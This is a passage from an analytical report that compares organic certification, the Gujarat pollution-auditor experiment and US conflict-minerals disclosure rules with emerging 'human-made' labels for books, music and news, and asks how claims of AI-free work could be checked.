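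There is no estimate of how much food sold as organic was fraudulent before and after the rule. Complaints and seizures can't provide one because they cover only the cases somebody noticed. Certifiers' tests can't either, because the farms they choose to test don't represent the whole market. USDA could buy organic food from ordinary shops and test it, as it did for its *2010-2011 Pilot Study*, which tested 571 samples of fruit and vegetables for about 200 pesticides. Repeating this every few years with a wider range of foods would show whether residues were becoming more or less common, although it would miss any fraud that left no residue.

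The rule has also burdened honest farmers. Certifiers have raised their fees, and USDA acknowledges that organic system plans have grown much longer. It now encourages a shared template for the plans and more flexible inspections. Jennifer Tucker, who heads its organic programme, told the board in May 2026 that she would rather have a four-hour inspection that finds fraud than an eight-hour one that doesn't.

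### When the inspected party pays the inspector

Organic farms choose and pay their certifiers. A certifier that finds violations may lose customers to one that doesn't, and under the current rules it also pays for the laboratory tests that could reveal those violations. Several people who commented on the 2012 rule wanted USDA or another third party to choose which farms to test. USDA refused, saying that certifiers already had to have procedures to prevent conflicts of interest, that it audited them regularly, and that it had no reason to think testing would differ from their other work.

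Good experimental evidence about this problem exists, though it comes from factories. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. On paper, an auditor could work for the same factory for no more than three consecutive years and could lose its licence for false reports.

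The audit system produced mostly useless numbers. The average factory paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one would cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements. The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

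The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half carried on as before, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
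- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks more closely earned more.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut theirs. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

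Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The researchers introduced the four parts as a package and can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some rechecks. The new system didn't end false reporting, as auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

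The Gujarat experiment undermines USDA's argument that existing safeguards are enough, because Gujarat had safeguards too. Gujarat's factories are very different from Iowa's organic farms, though, and false reporting may well be much less common among organic certifiers. The experiment also suggests a fairly cheap trial, in which USDA could pay for a random set of residue tests from a central fund, have somebody else choose the farms, and compare the results with the certifiers' own.

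### What carries over to AI

Much of the organic system's design would work for claims about AI. A certifier could publish a list of permitted and forbidden tools and update it every year, as the organic board does with substances. It could excuse accidental use, as ICML's stricter policy did, without excusing the same amount of deliberate use. The certifiers whose human-made labels copy the organic model could check some books at random and others in response to complaints. They could also pay examiners from a central fund so that authors don't choose their own.

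Rechecking examiners' work would be harder than rechecking pollution readings in Gujarat. There, a second person could measure the smoke from the same chimney a couple of weeks later, and a large gap between the readings suggested that the first was wrong. If two examiners interview the same novelist about her drafts and agree, they may both have been fooled. To test for this, a certifier could occasionally send examiners manuscripts that volunteers had secretly written with AI and count how many they caught.

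Rivals can also help spot false claims. Other novelists will be the first to notice someone who publishes a book every fortnight, just as other farmers would notice someone selling organic corn for less than it costs to grow. That pace only justifies a closer look, since a few people do write very fast.

Mass balance can be applied to AI claims only where the forbidden activity needs something scarce that an auditor can count. Computing power may limit large-scale AI training much as land limits organic corn, which is why proposals for AI treaties rely on accounting for computing power. No comparable resource limits a novelist's use of a chatbot.

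The biggest difference between checking organic farming and checking AI-free writing is the evidence a violation leaves. A farmer who sprays a field has to buy the chemical, store it and drive a sprayer across the land where the neighbours can see it. The residue may fade, but an inspector who arrives unannounced could still find the drums in the barn, and if she misses them, she can inspect the same fields the next year. If a novelist asks a chatbot how her story should end, the chatbot company may have a record of the conversation, but there may be no trace of it in the book, and an inspector who visited her house would find only a desk and a laptop, which any novelist might have.

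## Conflict minerals: tracing a supply chain to its source

An organic inspector can visit the field where a farm says it grew its wheat, but a phone maker can rarely visit the mine that produced the tin in its phones, because the metal has passed through many companies and the mine may be in a war zone. Even so, since 2014, companies that sell shares in the United States have had to report whether metals in their products may have helped pay for fighting in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). About a thousand companies file a report each year, and most of those that investigate in depth cannot say where their metals came from.

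### Four metals and a disclosure law

The law covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Manufacturers use tin in solder, tantalum in the capacitors that store energy in phones, tungsten in drill bits, and gold in jewellery and electronics. Miners in the eastern DRC dig for all four, often with hand tools, in a region where researchers counted about 120 armed groups in 2020.

*Conflict Minerals* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how armed groups make money from mining. They charge diggers a daily fee to enter a mine and collect monthly payments from traders and pit managers. United Nations investigators estimated that such fees brought armed groups in North Kivu province at least $15,000 a month.

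Congress responded in July 2010 with section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, to write a disclosure rule. The SEC adopted one in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. The rule doesn't forbid buying from a mine that an armed group controls. Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* notes that a company faces no sanction if it discovers that its purchases supported the conflict, as long as it reports this. Congress hoped that publicity would make companies more careful and so reduce armed groups' income.

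The law calls a product "DRC conflict free" if none of these minerals in it directly or indirectly finance or benefit armed groups in the DRC or a neighbouring country. A phone with Congolese tin can meet this definition if no armed group profited from the tin. So a company that knows only the country of origin still has to find out who collected money at the mine.

### From the first inquiry to the report

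Suppose a company sells headphones and its shares trade in New York. It first decides whether the rule applies. The rule applies if the company makes a product, or pays someone else to make it, and one of the four metals is necessary to the product's function or production. The solder in the headphones contains tin, so the rule applies.

The company then makes what the SEC calls a reasonable country-of-origin inquiry. The SEC doesn't prescribe a method, but it requires good faith. Nearly all companies send their suppliers a questionnaire, usually the industry's standard Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, to find out which smelters or refiners processed the metal. If reasonably reliable answers show that the tin came from outside the region, or from scrap, the company can report that and stop.

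If the company has reason to believe that the tin may have come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, and may not be scrap, it must carry out due diligence by investigating the tin's source and chain of custody (the documented path from mine to buyer) under a recognised framework. Most companies use the framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which includes independent audits of smelters. The company describes its due diligence in a conflict minerals report, files the report with the SEC and posts it on its website.

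The rule also provides for an independent audit of the report. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company designed its due diligence to fit the framework and whether it did what it described, but doesn't trace the tin itself. A company could therefore pass the audit and still have bought tin that funded a militia. In 2016 GAO warned that Congress lacked information on how accurate these audits were, and recommended that the Commerce Department assess them. The department had not done so by February 2023.

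Companies word their conclusions carefully. Apple's report for 2025, as quoted by the technology news site 9to5Mac, "found no reasonable basis for concluding" that any smelter or refiner identified in its supply chain had financed or benefited armed groups. This claim is about the evidence Apple gathered, so it could be true even if some of the metal did fund a militia. Apple can defend it, but would find it difficult to defend a flat statement that no armed group had ever profited.

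### Why auditors concentrate on smelters

Thousands of mines supply these metals and a vast number of factories use them, but relatively few smelters and refiners process them. This makes smelting a chokepoint where auditors can inspect every firm. The smelter is also the last good place to check where ore came from, because it melts ore from many suppliers together, and nobody can tell from the resulting bar of tin which part came from which mine. Before smelting, the ore still has its paperwork and some of the surrounding rock, which can help identify its origin.

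The best-known audit programme is the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, run by an industry body, the Responsible Minerals Initiative. Independent assessors examine a smelter's management and purchasing, and the programme publishes a list of the smelters that meet its standard. The headphone company can compare this list with the smelters its suppliers named. About 79% of companies that filed in 2023 used data from such a smelter audit programme, and one reported dropping every smelter that didn't conform.

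This arrangement saves a lot of work because one audit can serve hundreds of companies. But the headphone company still has to know which smelters it depends on. According to GAO, 42% of the companies that surveyed suppliers in 2023 didn't hear back from all of them, and 43% of filers complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers list the smelters for everything they sell, including parts the company never bought.

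Some smelters have also withdrawn from the audits because they see no need to take part, and many of their direct customers are outside the SEC's rule. Those that stay often treat the origins of their ore as a trade secret. Some programmes therefore give buyers only a risk category or a combined list of countries for all the audited smelters, so a buyer can learn that a smelter passed without learning where its ore came from.

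### Tagging ore at the mine

A smelter's auditor relies on documents from further up the supply chain, and much of this paperwork starts when ore is tagged. After inspectors validate a mine as free of armed groups, workers bag its ore and attach an identifying plastic tag to each bag. The tags and their records accompany the ore to the point of export.

The inspections behind the tags are patchy. Under a regional certification system, a mine with a "green" rating needs a new inspection every year. A Congolese official told GAO that inspectors had visited only about two-thirds of the country's small-scale mines between 2017 and 2021. Many of the mines are remote, and some are dangerous to reach.

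The more serious problem is ore that enters the system with a false origin. In April 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tagging scheme had let ore from unvalidated mines in North and South Kivu, some occupied by armed groups, be tagged as coming from validated ones. United Nations investigators have also found smugglers using a scheme's documents to pass off illicit ore as legitimate. In December 2023 they reported that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, and six months later that armed groups there, including the rebel movement M23, still controlled the trade. Smugglers took some of the ore to Rwanda, whose recorded tantalum exports had risen 50% in a year. An auditor doing a mass balance, as for organic grain, would check whether Rwanda's own mines could account for the increase.

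Even a scheme that stops much of the conflict ore can leave a lot in the supply. The International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited 829 mines in the eastern DRC between 2021 and 2023 and found armed groups at 29% of them. If a scheme refused tags to half of those mines but tagged all the rest, about 17% of the tagged mines would still have armed groups. The one-half figure is hypothetical, since nobody has measured what share the schemes catch.

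Tracing schemes uncover problems. One organisation recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year and classed 159 of them as highly serious. A 2020 study compared similar mining areas with and without tracing. Households in the traced areas reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers, but they didn't report feeling safer.

Gold is much harder to trace because it is easy to melt and valuable enough to smuggle in small amounts. Exporting hand-mined gold legally has also been expensive. IMPACT, a non-governmental organisation, put the cost at 12% or 19% of the gold's value in 2021, depending on the province. Most of the gold from small mines leaves through neighbouring countries, usually for Dubai.

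Technology can help with parts of this. A Swiss refiner and the University of Lausanne have developed a "geoforensic passport", which compares the composition of gold with samples from known mines. This product test is promising for gold that has not yet been mixed with gold from other sources. Others have proposed storing the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Industry specialists pointed out to GAO that this depends on the accuracy of the data first entered, a weakness that signed typing logs share.

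### What the companies reported

In 2023, 1,017 companies filed disclosures, down from 1,321 in 2014. GAO drew a random sample of 100 filings to estimate what the companies had found. The second column of figures covers only the companies that went on to conduct due diligence.

| What companies reported about their metals | After the first inquiry | After due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| May have come from the DRC or a neighbour | 47% | 33% |
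| Did not come from there | 15% | 0% |
| All from scrap or recycling | 1% | 0% |
| Could not determine the origin | 33% | 62% |
| No clear answer | 4% | 5% |

The zeros are less striking than they look, because a company that rules out the region at the first stage doesn't have to continue. The 62% matters more, because these companies had followed a recognised procedure and still couldn't tell whether their metals came from the region.

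They also don't seem to be getting much better at it. The share was 61% in 2018, according to FreightWaves' *GAO releases yearly report on conflict minerals regulation compliance*, and 53% in 2022, according to GAO's earlier *Conflict Minerals* report on that year's filings. The 2023 estimates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so the change since 2022 may be due to chance.

Only 15% of the sampled companies that did due diligence in 2023 could say whether their metals had benefited armed groups, and all of them said no. Responsible purchasing is probably part of the reason none said yes, and much of the region's gold goes to buyers the rule doesn't cover. But a company that suspects a bad answer can also stop investigating and report that it "could not determine" the answer, which may be literally true and is safer for its reputation than admitting it financed an armed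 group.

### "Undeterminable" and the court ruling

The SEC expected that some companies would be unable to determine where their minerals came from. According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, its rule let them describe products as "DRC conflict undeterminable", but only during a transition period. After that, a company that couldn't establish that a product was conflict free would have had to report that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". This wording would have applied both to a company that knew its tin had funded a militia and to one that had failed to trace its tin.

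The National Association of Manufacturers sued, arguing among other things that the government was forcing companies to condemn themselves. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in April 2014 and reaffirmed its decision in 2015 after a rehearing (*National Association of Manufacturers v. Securities and Exchange Commission*).

American courts have two main tests for laws that require businesses to make statements. *National Ass'n of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2016), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, describes the general test, under which the government must have a substantial interest and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary. A more lenient test applies to some disclosures of plain, uncontroversial facts, such as the country where a cow was raised.

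The majority held that the lenient test covered only advertising and labels at the point of sale, so it didn't apply to an annual report on a website. The rule then failed the stricter test, for the reasons the judges had given in 2014. They also held that it would fail even the lenient test. The government had not shown that the disclosures would reduce the suffering in the DRC, an idea the judges called "entirely unproven". They considered "conflict free" a moral judgement and said the law made a company "confess blood on its hands".

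The dissenting judge thought the dispute over the phrase "DRC conflict free" was overblown, since Congress had defined it and a company could add whatever explanation it liked. The manufacturers had objected only to the prescribed words, not to investigating their products or listing those that failed to qualify. The dissent also found it odd that, under the majority's view, the government could more easily require the phrase on every package than once a year on a website.

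The dissent seems more persuasive on whether the phrase was factual, since a defined term can be checked. The majority had a better point about how readers would take it. Most people who read that a phone has "not been found to be conflict free" will probably assume something worse than that a supplier didn't return a form.

The ruling struck down only the compelled statement. SEC staff then told companies they didn't have to use any of the three descriptions and needed the independent audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". None of the 100 companies in GAO's 2023 sample used the label, and only seven of all 1,017 filers submitted an audit.

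### Enforcement since 2017

In April 2017, SEC staff went further and announced that they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the due diligence and the conflict minerals report. The law firm Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms that this relief still applied in May 2026. Companies must still make a good-faith effort to find the country of origin and publish a short account of the result. The staff's statement doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still enforce the whole rule, but companies have had nine years to come to expect that they won't.

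Many companies do the extra work anyway. Some told GAO that their customers expect it and they fear losing business. Others in the industry thought the statement had led some companies to report less or not file at all.

The rule may not last. A House committee voted 30–24 in January 2026 to advance a repeal bill, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 7085* (2026). In June, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the requirements. They cited an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. The $709 million is a lot for so many inconclusive reports, but it is less than a quarter of the $3–4 billion initial cost the SEC had predicted.

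### What happened to the violence

GAO used monthly records of violent events from 2004 to 2022 to compare parts of the eastern DRC that the law was likely to affect strongly with parts it would affect less. It adjusted for mineral prices, rainfall, earlier violence and lasting differences between places. Violence did not fall in the affected territories relative to the others, and it spread around small-scale gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the estimated increase in the monthly chance of a violent event was 43–95% of the average before the law.

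For each neighbouring country, GAO combined data from other countries to build a comparison that resembled it before 2010. Later violence in the neighbouring countries was about what one would expect without the law.

GAO also reviewed academic studies with mostly similar findings. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim studied the period before 2013 and found more looting of civilians and violence against them. They suggest that armed groups turned to robbery after losing income from mines. Nik Stoop and colleagues found in 2018 that battles, looting and attacks on civilians had increased in territories with an average number of gold mines. In a 2023 study, Jeffrey Bloem found that the probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016. He also found 42–51% fewer workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that researchers had visited, and suggests that some who lost their jobs joined armed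 groups.

A 2024 study by Bok Baik and colleagues is more favourable. It found that after companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. The difference makes sense because much Congolese gold goes to jewellers in the Middle East and Asia, whom the rule doesn't cover.

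The SEC objected that GAO was inferring causes from flawed statistics and blaming the rule for effects of the Dodd-Frank Act. GAO adjusted its model and got similar results. But part of the objection is reasonable, because GAO's "after" period starts in July 2010, two years before the rule existed, and includes the Congolese president's ban on mining in three provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. GAO also used that ban to help decide which territories counted as affected. Its results therefore probably describe the combined effect of the law, the ban and the loss of buyers, and can't isolate the effect of companies filing reports.

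The leaders of the House Financial Services Committee argue that the rule drove American firms out of Central Africa and left the region to China. They quote a Rwandan minister who said the result was an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one. Industry representatives, by contrast, told GAO that the rule had made companies learn about their suppliers and had encouraged responsible sourcing. Both can be right, because a company that learns how hard it is to check Congolese tin may sensibly buy tin elsewhere. Experts told GAO that they had never expected the rule alone to reduce violence much. Armed groups have other income. M23, for example, was earning about $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods across a single border crossing.

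### Looking for a chokepoint in AI use

A certifier of human-made books should expect many cases that it can't decide. A novelist may have a clean detector result, no surviving drafts and a plausible account of how she worked. If the only verdicts are "human" and "not human", the certifier will have to treat her either as proven honest or as a suspect. "Undetermined" is more accurate, but it needs rules, because the American experience suggests that people will keep using it if it has no consequences. The certifier could say what it had checked, withhold the mark until better evidence arrived, and publish how many applications ended this way.

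A well-checked label could also fail to do what its supporters want. If they want to protect writers' incomes, for example, some of those writers could lose work even if every label is true. Publishers that need certified books may prefer authors who already keep detailed digital records and drop those who dictate or write in longhand, much as some buyers avoided honest Congolese miners.

The companies that run the popular chatbots seem suited to the smelter's role. There are few large ones, they process a great deal of AI text, and they can see the output before an author rewrites it and hides its origin. With an author's permission, a certifier could ask a provider whether her account had produced passages resembling her book. If the provider found none, that would support a narrow claim about one account over the period covered by the provider's records.

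It would miss use of a friend's account or another company's app, and any plot idea that she had put into her own words. Searching everybody's conversations for matching passages would catch some of these cases, but it would be an alarming invasion of privacy. Providers also have little reason to help. Smelters accepted audits because large customers demanded them, and some left when the pressure eased. Data centres are a worse place to look for a novelist's chatbot use, since an operator that rents out computers may not know what its customers are writing. They are more promising for detecting very large training runs, which need many specialised chips in one place.

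Private machines are the biggest difficulty. Anyone can download a model, run it on a good laptop and leave no record with a provider. Tin ore has to go through a smelter before it can be used in a phone, but a downloaded model is already finished, and people can copy it freely. If cheats learn that certifiers check with providers, many will switch to private models, much as armed groups turned from tin to gold, and a provider's report that it has no record of use will then mean little.

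A provider check would be more useful for peer review than for novels. The conference knows which paper the reviewer had and which few weeks to ask about, and many people who break the rule do so casually, in a hurry, with whatever chatbot they normally use.

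## Human-made labels and company pledges

Certifiers of human-made books have no central facility to inspect, so most labels start with the maker's own statement that no AI was used. Some schemes also require the maker to sign a contract, and a few examine the work itself. Companies have begun to make similar promises about whole films and advertising campaigns, where one person vouches for the work of dozens of others.

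### From free badges to paid examinations

The simplest labels are pictures that anyone can copy. human-made.it offers a free badge to creators and to non-creators who want to show support for the arts. In *Made by Humans*, the composer Lera Auerbach sets a clearer standard for her mark, which bars generative AI from originating or materially transforming a work's content. Artists still declare for themselves that they meet it. Publishers can also vouch for themselves. Pape (2026) reports in *Made by humans* that the German publisher Loewe introduced a "Without AI" label in February 2026.

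Manual do Usuário's *I don't really like the "Human-made" badging trend* reports an objection from the blogger Case Duckworth, who argues that site owners who don't use AI can just say so, without a third party. He is right about badges that nobody checks. Visitors learn no more from them than from the owner's own statement, and may think somebody has checked the claim.

AI-Free, a start-up, asks for slightly more. Applicants fill in a survey, upload part of their work and sign a declaration, which takes a few minutes, according to Digital Camera World's *Photographers can now get an "AI-free" badge showing that work is human-made*. The company doesn't ask photographers for the unedited camera file, although comparing it with the finished picture would be an obvious check.

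The Authors Guild's Human Authored mark is much better established. By March 2026, when the Guild opened the scheme to non-members, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, Publishers Weekly (2026) reported. Non-members prove their identity through an outside service, then sign a licence and pay $10 for each book. The Guild gives each book a number that anyone can look up in a public database, but it doesn't read the manuscript.

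The Society of Authors runs a sister scheme in Britain, and the Writers' Union of Canada opened its own, the *Human Authored Program*, in November 2026. The union had registered close to a hundred authors by the next morning, according to John Degen's blog, The Book (and Bird) Room. The program accepts only members' books published since 2020, on the grounds that machine-written books hardly existed before then.

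Books By People, a British company, certifies publishers instead of individual books. The Hustle's *In the AI age, human-made is the new organic* describes a questionnaire about a publisher's workflows and AI use, and Geek Native mentions plans for annual spot checks. Applying is free, but Books By People's *Become a Certified Publisher* says approved publishers pay an annual fee based on how many titles they publish. The company therefore earns nothing from a publisher it turns down, so it has the same reason to be lenient as an organic certifier.

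| Scheme | What it rules out | Evidence it asks for | Who checks | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human-made.it | Generative AI in the creative process | None | Nobody | Free |
| AI-Free | Most AI use, but not routine tasks such as cropping | Survey, sample, signed declaration | Nobody; it relies on honesty | First 10,000 certificates free |
| Human Authored (US) | More than a trifling amount of AI text | Signed licence; identity check for non-members | Nobody beforehand; staff and readers watch for misuse | Non-members, $10 a title |
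| Human Authored (Canada) | AI-generated text | Signed legal declaration | Nobody beforehand | Open only to union members |
| Books By People | AI writing, but not formatting or brainstorming | Publisher's questionnaire | The company, with spot checks | Publisher, by number of titles |
| Verify My Writing | A "human score" below 95 out of 100 | The manuscript | The detector Pangram | Author, up to about $100 |
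| Made by Humans (Press Gazette) | Nothing outright; it rates content by AI use | The article, pictures, audio or video | Detectors, then the outlet's editors | Publisher, per use |

Proudly Human, founded by Australia's former chief scientist Alan Finkel, says it makes a "forensic study" of each work. In 2026 it certified *Maps of Hope*, a collection of Pope Leo XIV's speeches on education and AI. *Australia’s former Chief Scientist says AI a threat to human creativity*, a news item from ACU, the Australian university behind the book, quotes Finkel as saying that everything in the book came through as clearly human-authored. The news item doesn't describe the method or give error rates, so a reader can't tell how much the certificate adds to a detector's score.

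Press Gazette, a British trade magazine for journalists, built a tool to check articles for AI-generated content after finding more than 1,000 articles that quoted fake or AI-generated experts. AOP's *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling editors to check for AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the tool works inside the newsroom's publishing system, rates an article "AI Generated", "AI Assisted" or "Human Made", and records each check. If it raises a warning, an editor must review the material but can then override the warning and publish.

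In November 2026, Press Gazette said it was believed to be the first news outlet independently verified as human-made. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified 'human-made' news outlet* that Press Gazette owns half of the joint venture behind the system and that its announcement mentions no separate outside audit. The word "independently" therefore overstates the verification. The record of checks is still useful, because an outside auditor could later count how often editors overrode a warning and ask them why. "Human-made" describes the published material, and Press Gazette's journalists still use AI for transcription, research and data analysis.

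### One name, different rules

A novelist who asks a chatbot to outline her book but writes every word herself qualifies as Human Authored in Canada, where the rules allow outlining and any other use that doesn't generate text. The Authors Guild said much the same when it expanded its scheme in March 2026, but the Guild's FAQ now allows outlining only "at a very high level".

It isn't clear whether she would breach her licence, because the FAQ also says that the definition applies only to the text. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* described even the exceptions for research and outlining as "a little disappointing" and called for a firmer line. That would be closer to what many readers probably assume the mark means, but harder to enforce.

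Authors may also struggle to know whether they have complied, so they could sign in good faith and be wrong. A reader commenting on Jane Friedman's website wrote that an author who had worked on a manuscript for years would have to know whether a chatbot ever fixed a paragraph in the third draft, or whether the first editor used AI without telling her.

### The case for a signed promise

Jane Friedman, who reports on publishing, wrote in 2026 that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful". Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, sent her a long reply, which Friedman published in full.

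Rasenberger argues that most authors are honest and worry about liability. An author who knowingly registers a book containing AI-generated text is liable for breach of contract and trademark infringement, and probably for consumer fraud. Rasenberger thinks few people would risk hundreds of thousands of dollars for an optional mark. She adds that contracts are "how much of our economy functions".

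The signature also makes the author accountable. An author accused of using AI can ordinarily reply that she never promised not to, but one who has signed the Guild's licence has made a specific statement about a specific book under a verified identity. If a book has several authors, each of them has to sign.

The scheme's other safeguards work best against mass production. The Guild limits each author to ten titles a year without special permission. Someone publishing 200 machine-written books a year would need 20 verified identities and $2,000 in fees to put the mark on all of them, and would probably not bother.

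A promise can be informative even when nobody checks it, provided that most people who used AI decline to make it. Suppose 30 of every 100 nonfiction books contain substantial AI text, and the other 70 authors all sign. If one in ten of the 30 who used AI also signs, 73 books carry the mark and 3 of them (about 4%) shouldn't. If half of the 30 sign, the share rises to 15 in 85, or nearly 18%. A reader is better off choosing a marked book in either case, but the benefit shrinks as more people lie.

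Nobody has measured the share of false signatures for books. ICML's reviewers are the nearest comparison, and more than a fifth of those surveyed under its no-AI policy admitted using a model. Many of them had no choice about reviewing, whereas an author can leave the mark off, so the share may be lower among authors. The survey is still a reason to doubt that a signature alone is strong evidence that a book was written without AI.

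### Objections to the honour system

Friedman worries less about scammers than about legitimate authors who aren't fully honest about their AI use or who think their use is acceptable. After talking to small presses that run their contracted authors' work through Pangram, she had a hunch that 25–50% of nonfiction works now contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. If authors mislead their publishers despite a book contract, a second contract with the Guild may not change much.

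The Guild has limited means of catching people who misuse its mark. Readers can check a registration number against the database to find out whether someone printed the mark without a licence. But to catch a licensed author who lied about using AI, the Guild would need a witness, a leaked chat history or a chatbot's reply left in the text by accident.

Money is another constraint. Rasenberger says that any lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no litigation fund. A $100,000 case would use up the fees from 10,000 non-member titles, even before the Guild paid for identity checks. The first 5,000 titles brought in no fees, because members certify their books for free. The Guild can still afford to send warning letters and ask Amazon to remove books, which may be enough in most cases. But an author who knows these figures will take the threat of a lawsuit less seriously.

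Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about scams, objects that such marks are deceptive by nature. Most shoppers will never read the licence and will assume that "certified" means somebody checked. This seems to be the strongest criticism and the easiest to answer. The Guild's current tagline is "Certifying Human Creativity in an AI World". A mark worded "The author declares that a human wrote this book" would describe what happened. Degen already describes his declaration as a promise.

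There is a similar argument in music, where some artists and record labels call their work "human-first". In Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026), Cynthia Zhu, co-founder of the music company HeartMuLa, argues that the phrase is worthless as a signal because anyone can type it. She thinks it becomes less trustworthy as it becomes more valuable, because people then have a reason to lie. She proposes that somebody with nothing to sell should own the definition, and that musicians should make a detailed declaration in the form they already fill in when they upload a song to a distributor. Musicians who lied would breach their contract and could lose their account.

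Jeffrey Anthony replies in *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* that the checkbox is cheap only until somebody disputes it. A distributor that removes a song and bans the musician then has to investigate, weigh evidence, hear appeals and perhaps go to court. Meanwhile, the musician can move to a competitor that asks fewer questions.

Anthony runs a rival scheme, the Certificate of Embodied Production. A trained analyst listens to every recording, and the musicians attest to whatever the analyst can't hear. The scheme also has a public registry, an appeals process and a way to revoke certificates. It forbids software that corrects a singer's pitch or moves a drummer's beats onto an exact grid, whether or not the software uses AI, but it allows AI tools that help with the final sound. The certificate could therefore mislead a fan who wanted "no AI", but Anthony's standard is at least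 specific enough to apply.

Austrian publishers rejected a blanket AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), a news item from a seller of AI writing tools that cites the Austrian press agency APA. An author can comply with the contract however much AI she used, as long as she discloses it truthfully. Her publisher knows her, can ask for drafts, and can claim breach of contract if she hid something. But readers don't learn what she disclosed unless the publisher passes it on.

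Disclosing AI use can also count against an author. In Fortune (2026), an author who disclosed AI use in a prizewinning memoir complained that the publishing industry "judges the confession" and not the book. If most publishers react this way, contracts that ask for disclosure will get fewer honest answers. A publisher could encourage honest answers by saying in advance which uses it accepts.

### When a claim turns out to be false

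Few false claims have become public, and the clearest ones didn't involve a certified book. Writer Beware recalls a cover artist who swore that the art for the novel *Bob the Wizard* was not AI-assisted, which turned out to be untrue. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes, including Game of the Year, from the French video game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. The studio had agreed when it entered that it had used no generative AI in development, but confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had used some. It said that it had accidentally left a few AI-made placeholder images in the released game and had replaced them within days.

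The game contained a tiny amount of AI material, but the rule covered development as well as the finished product, so the organisers' decision was consistent with it, even if the penalty looks harsh. The evidence came from the studio and from players who had seen the images before the update. Inspecting the game in December would have revealed no AI material.

The publisher Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 over suspected AI use. Waring (2026), in *Should we label books as written by humans?*, treats the British scheme as a safeguard against such cases. Ballard denies using AI herself, and nobody has shown otherwise. A signed declaration would have given Hachette a clearer contractual position, but it would not have established who was right. Depending on its wording, it might not have covered AI use by someone else working on the manuscript.

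The Authors Guild's FAQ describes heavy consequences for misuse but doesn't name any author who has faced them. The licence, as quoted by Writer Beware, requires an author whose book doesn't qualify to stop using the mark and, if the Guild asks, to tell distributors and customers about the problem. Other schemes have milder penalties. The Authenticity Initiative charges authors $50 a year for a seal. It says it would remove a dishonest author and permanently ban their pen name, but the author could easily adopt a new one.

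Certifiers can also stop operating. Authortegrity, the scheme that counted a book as human-authored if people had created half of it, released its app in October 2024 and had put it on hold by January 2026. A seal from such a scheme can stay on a printed cover for decades with nobody left to answer complaints.

### Promises that cover other people's work

Company pledges tend to be narrower than labels on books. In 2024 the soap brand Dove promised never to use AI to represent real women in its advertising. The clothing brand Aerie said in 2025 that it would use no AI-generated bodies or people. Either company could keep its word and still use AI to write an ad's slogan or create its background. The credits of the 2024 horror film *Heretic* make a broader claim, that nobody used generative AI in making the film.

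The more people a claim of no AI use covers, the less likely it is to be true. Suppose 20 people work on a campaign and each has a 10% chance of quietly using a chatbot for some part of it. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them uses one is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The company's claim would then be false about 88% of the time, even though 90% of its staff, on average, followed the rule.

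The 10% may be generous. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of employees said that they hid their AI use and presented AI-generated work as their own. The survey covered all kinds of jobs and asked about AI in general, so it doesn't give a rate for workplaces that have banned it. But it suggests that managers shouldn't conclude much from not having heard of any AI use. In Press Gazette's survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 63.5% said that their publication had no reliable way of checking for unauthorised use. Press Gazette has an interest in this result because it sells such a check, but the figure is believable.

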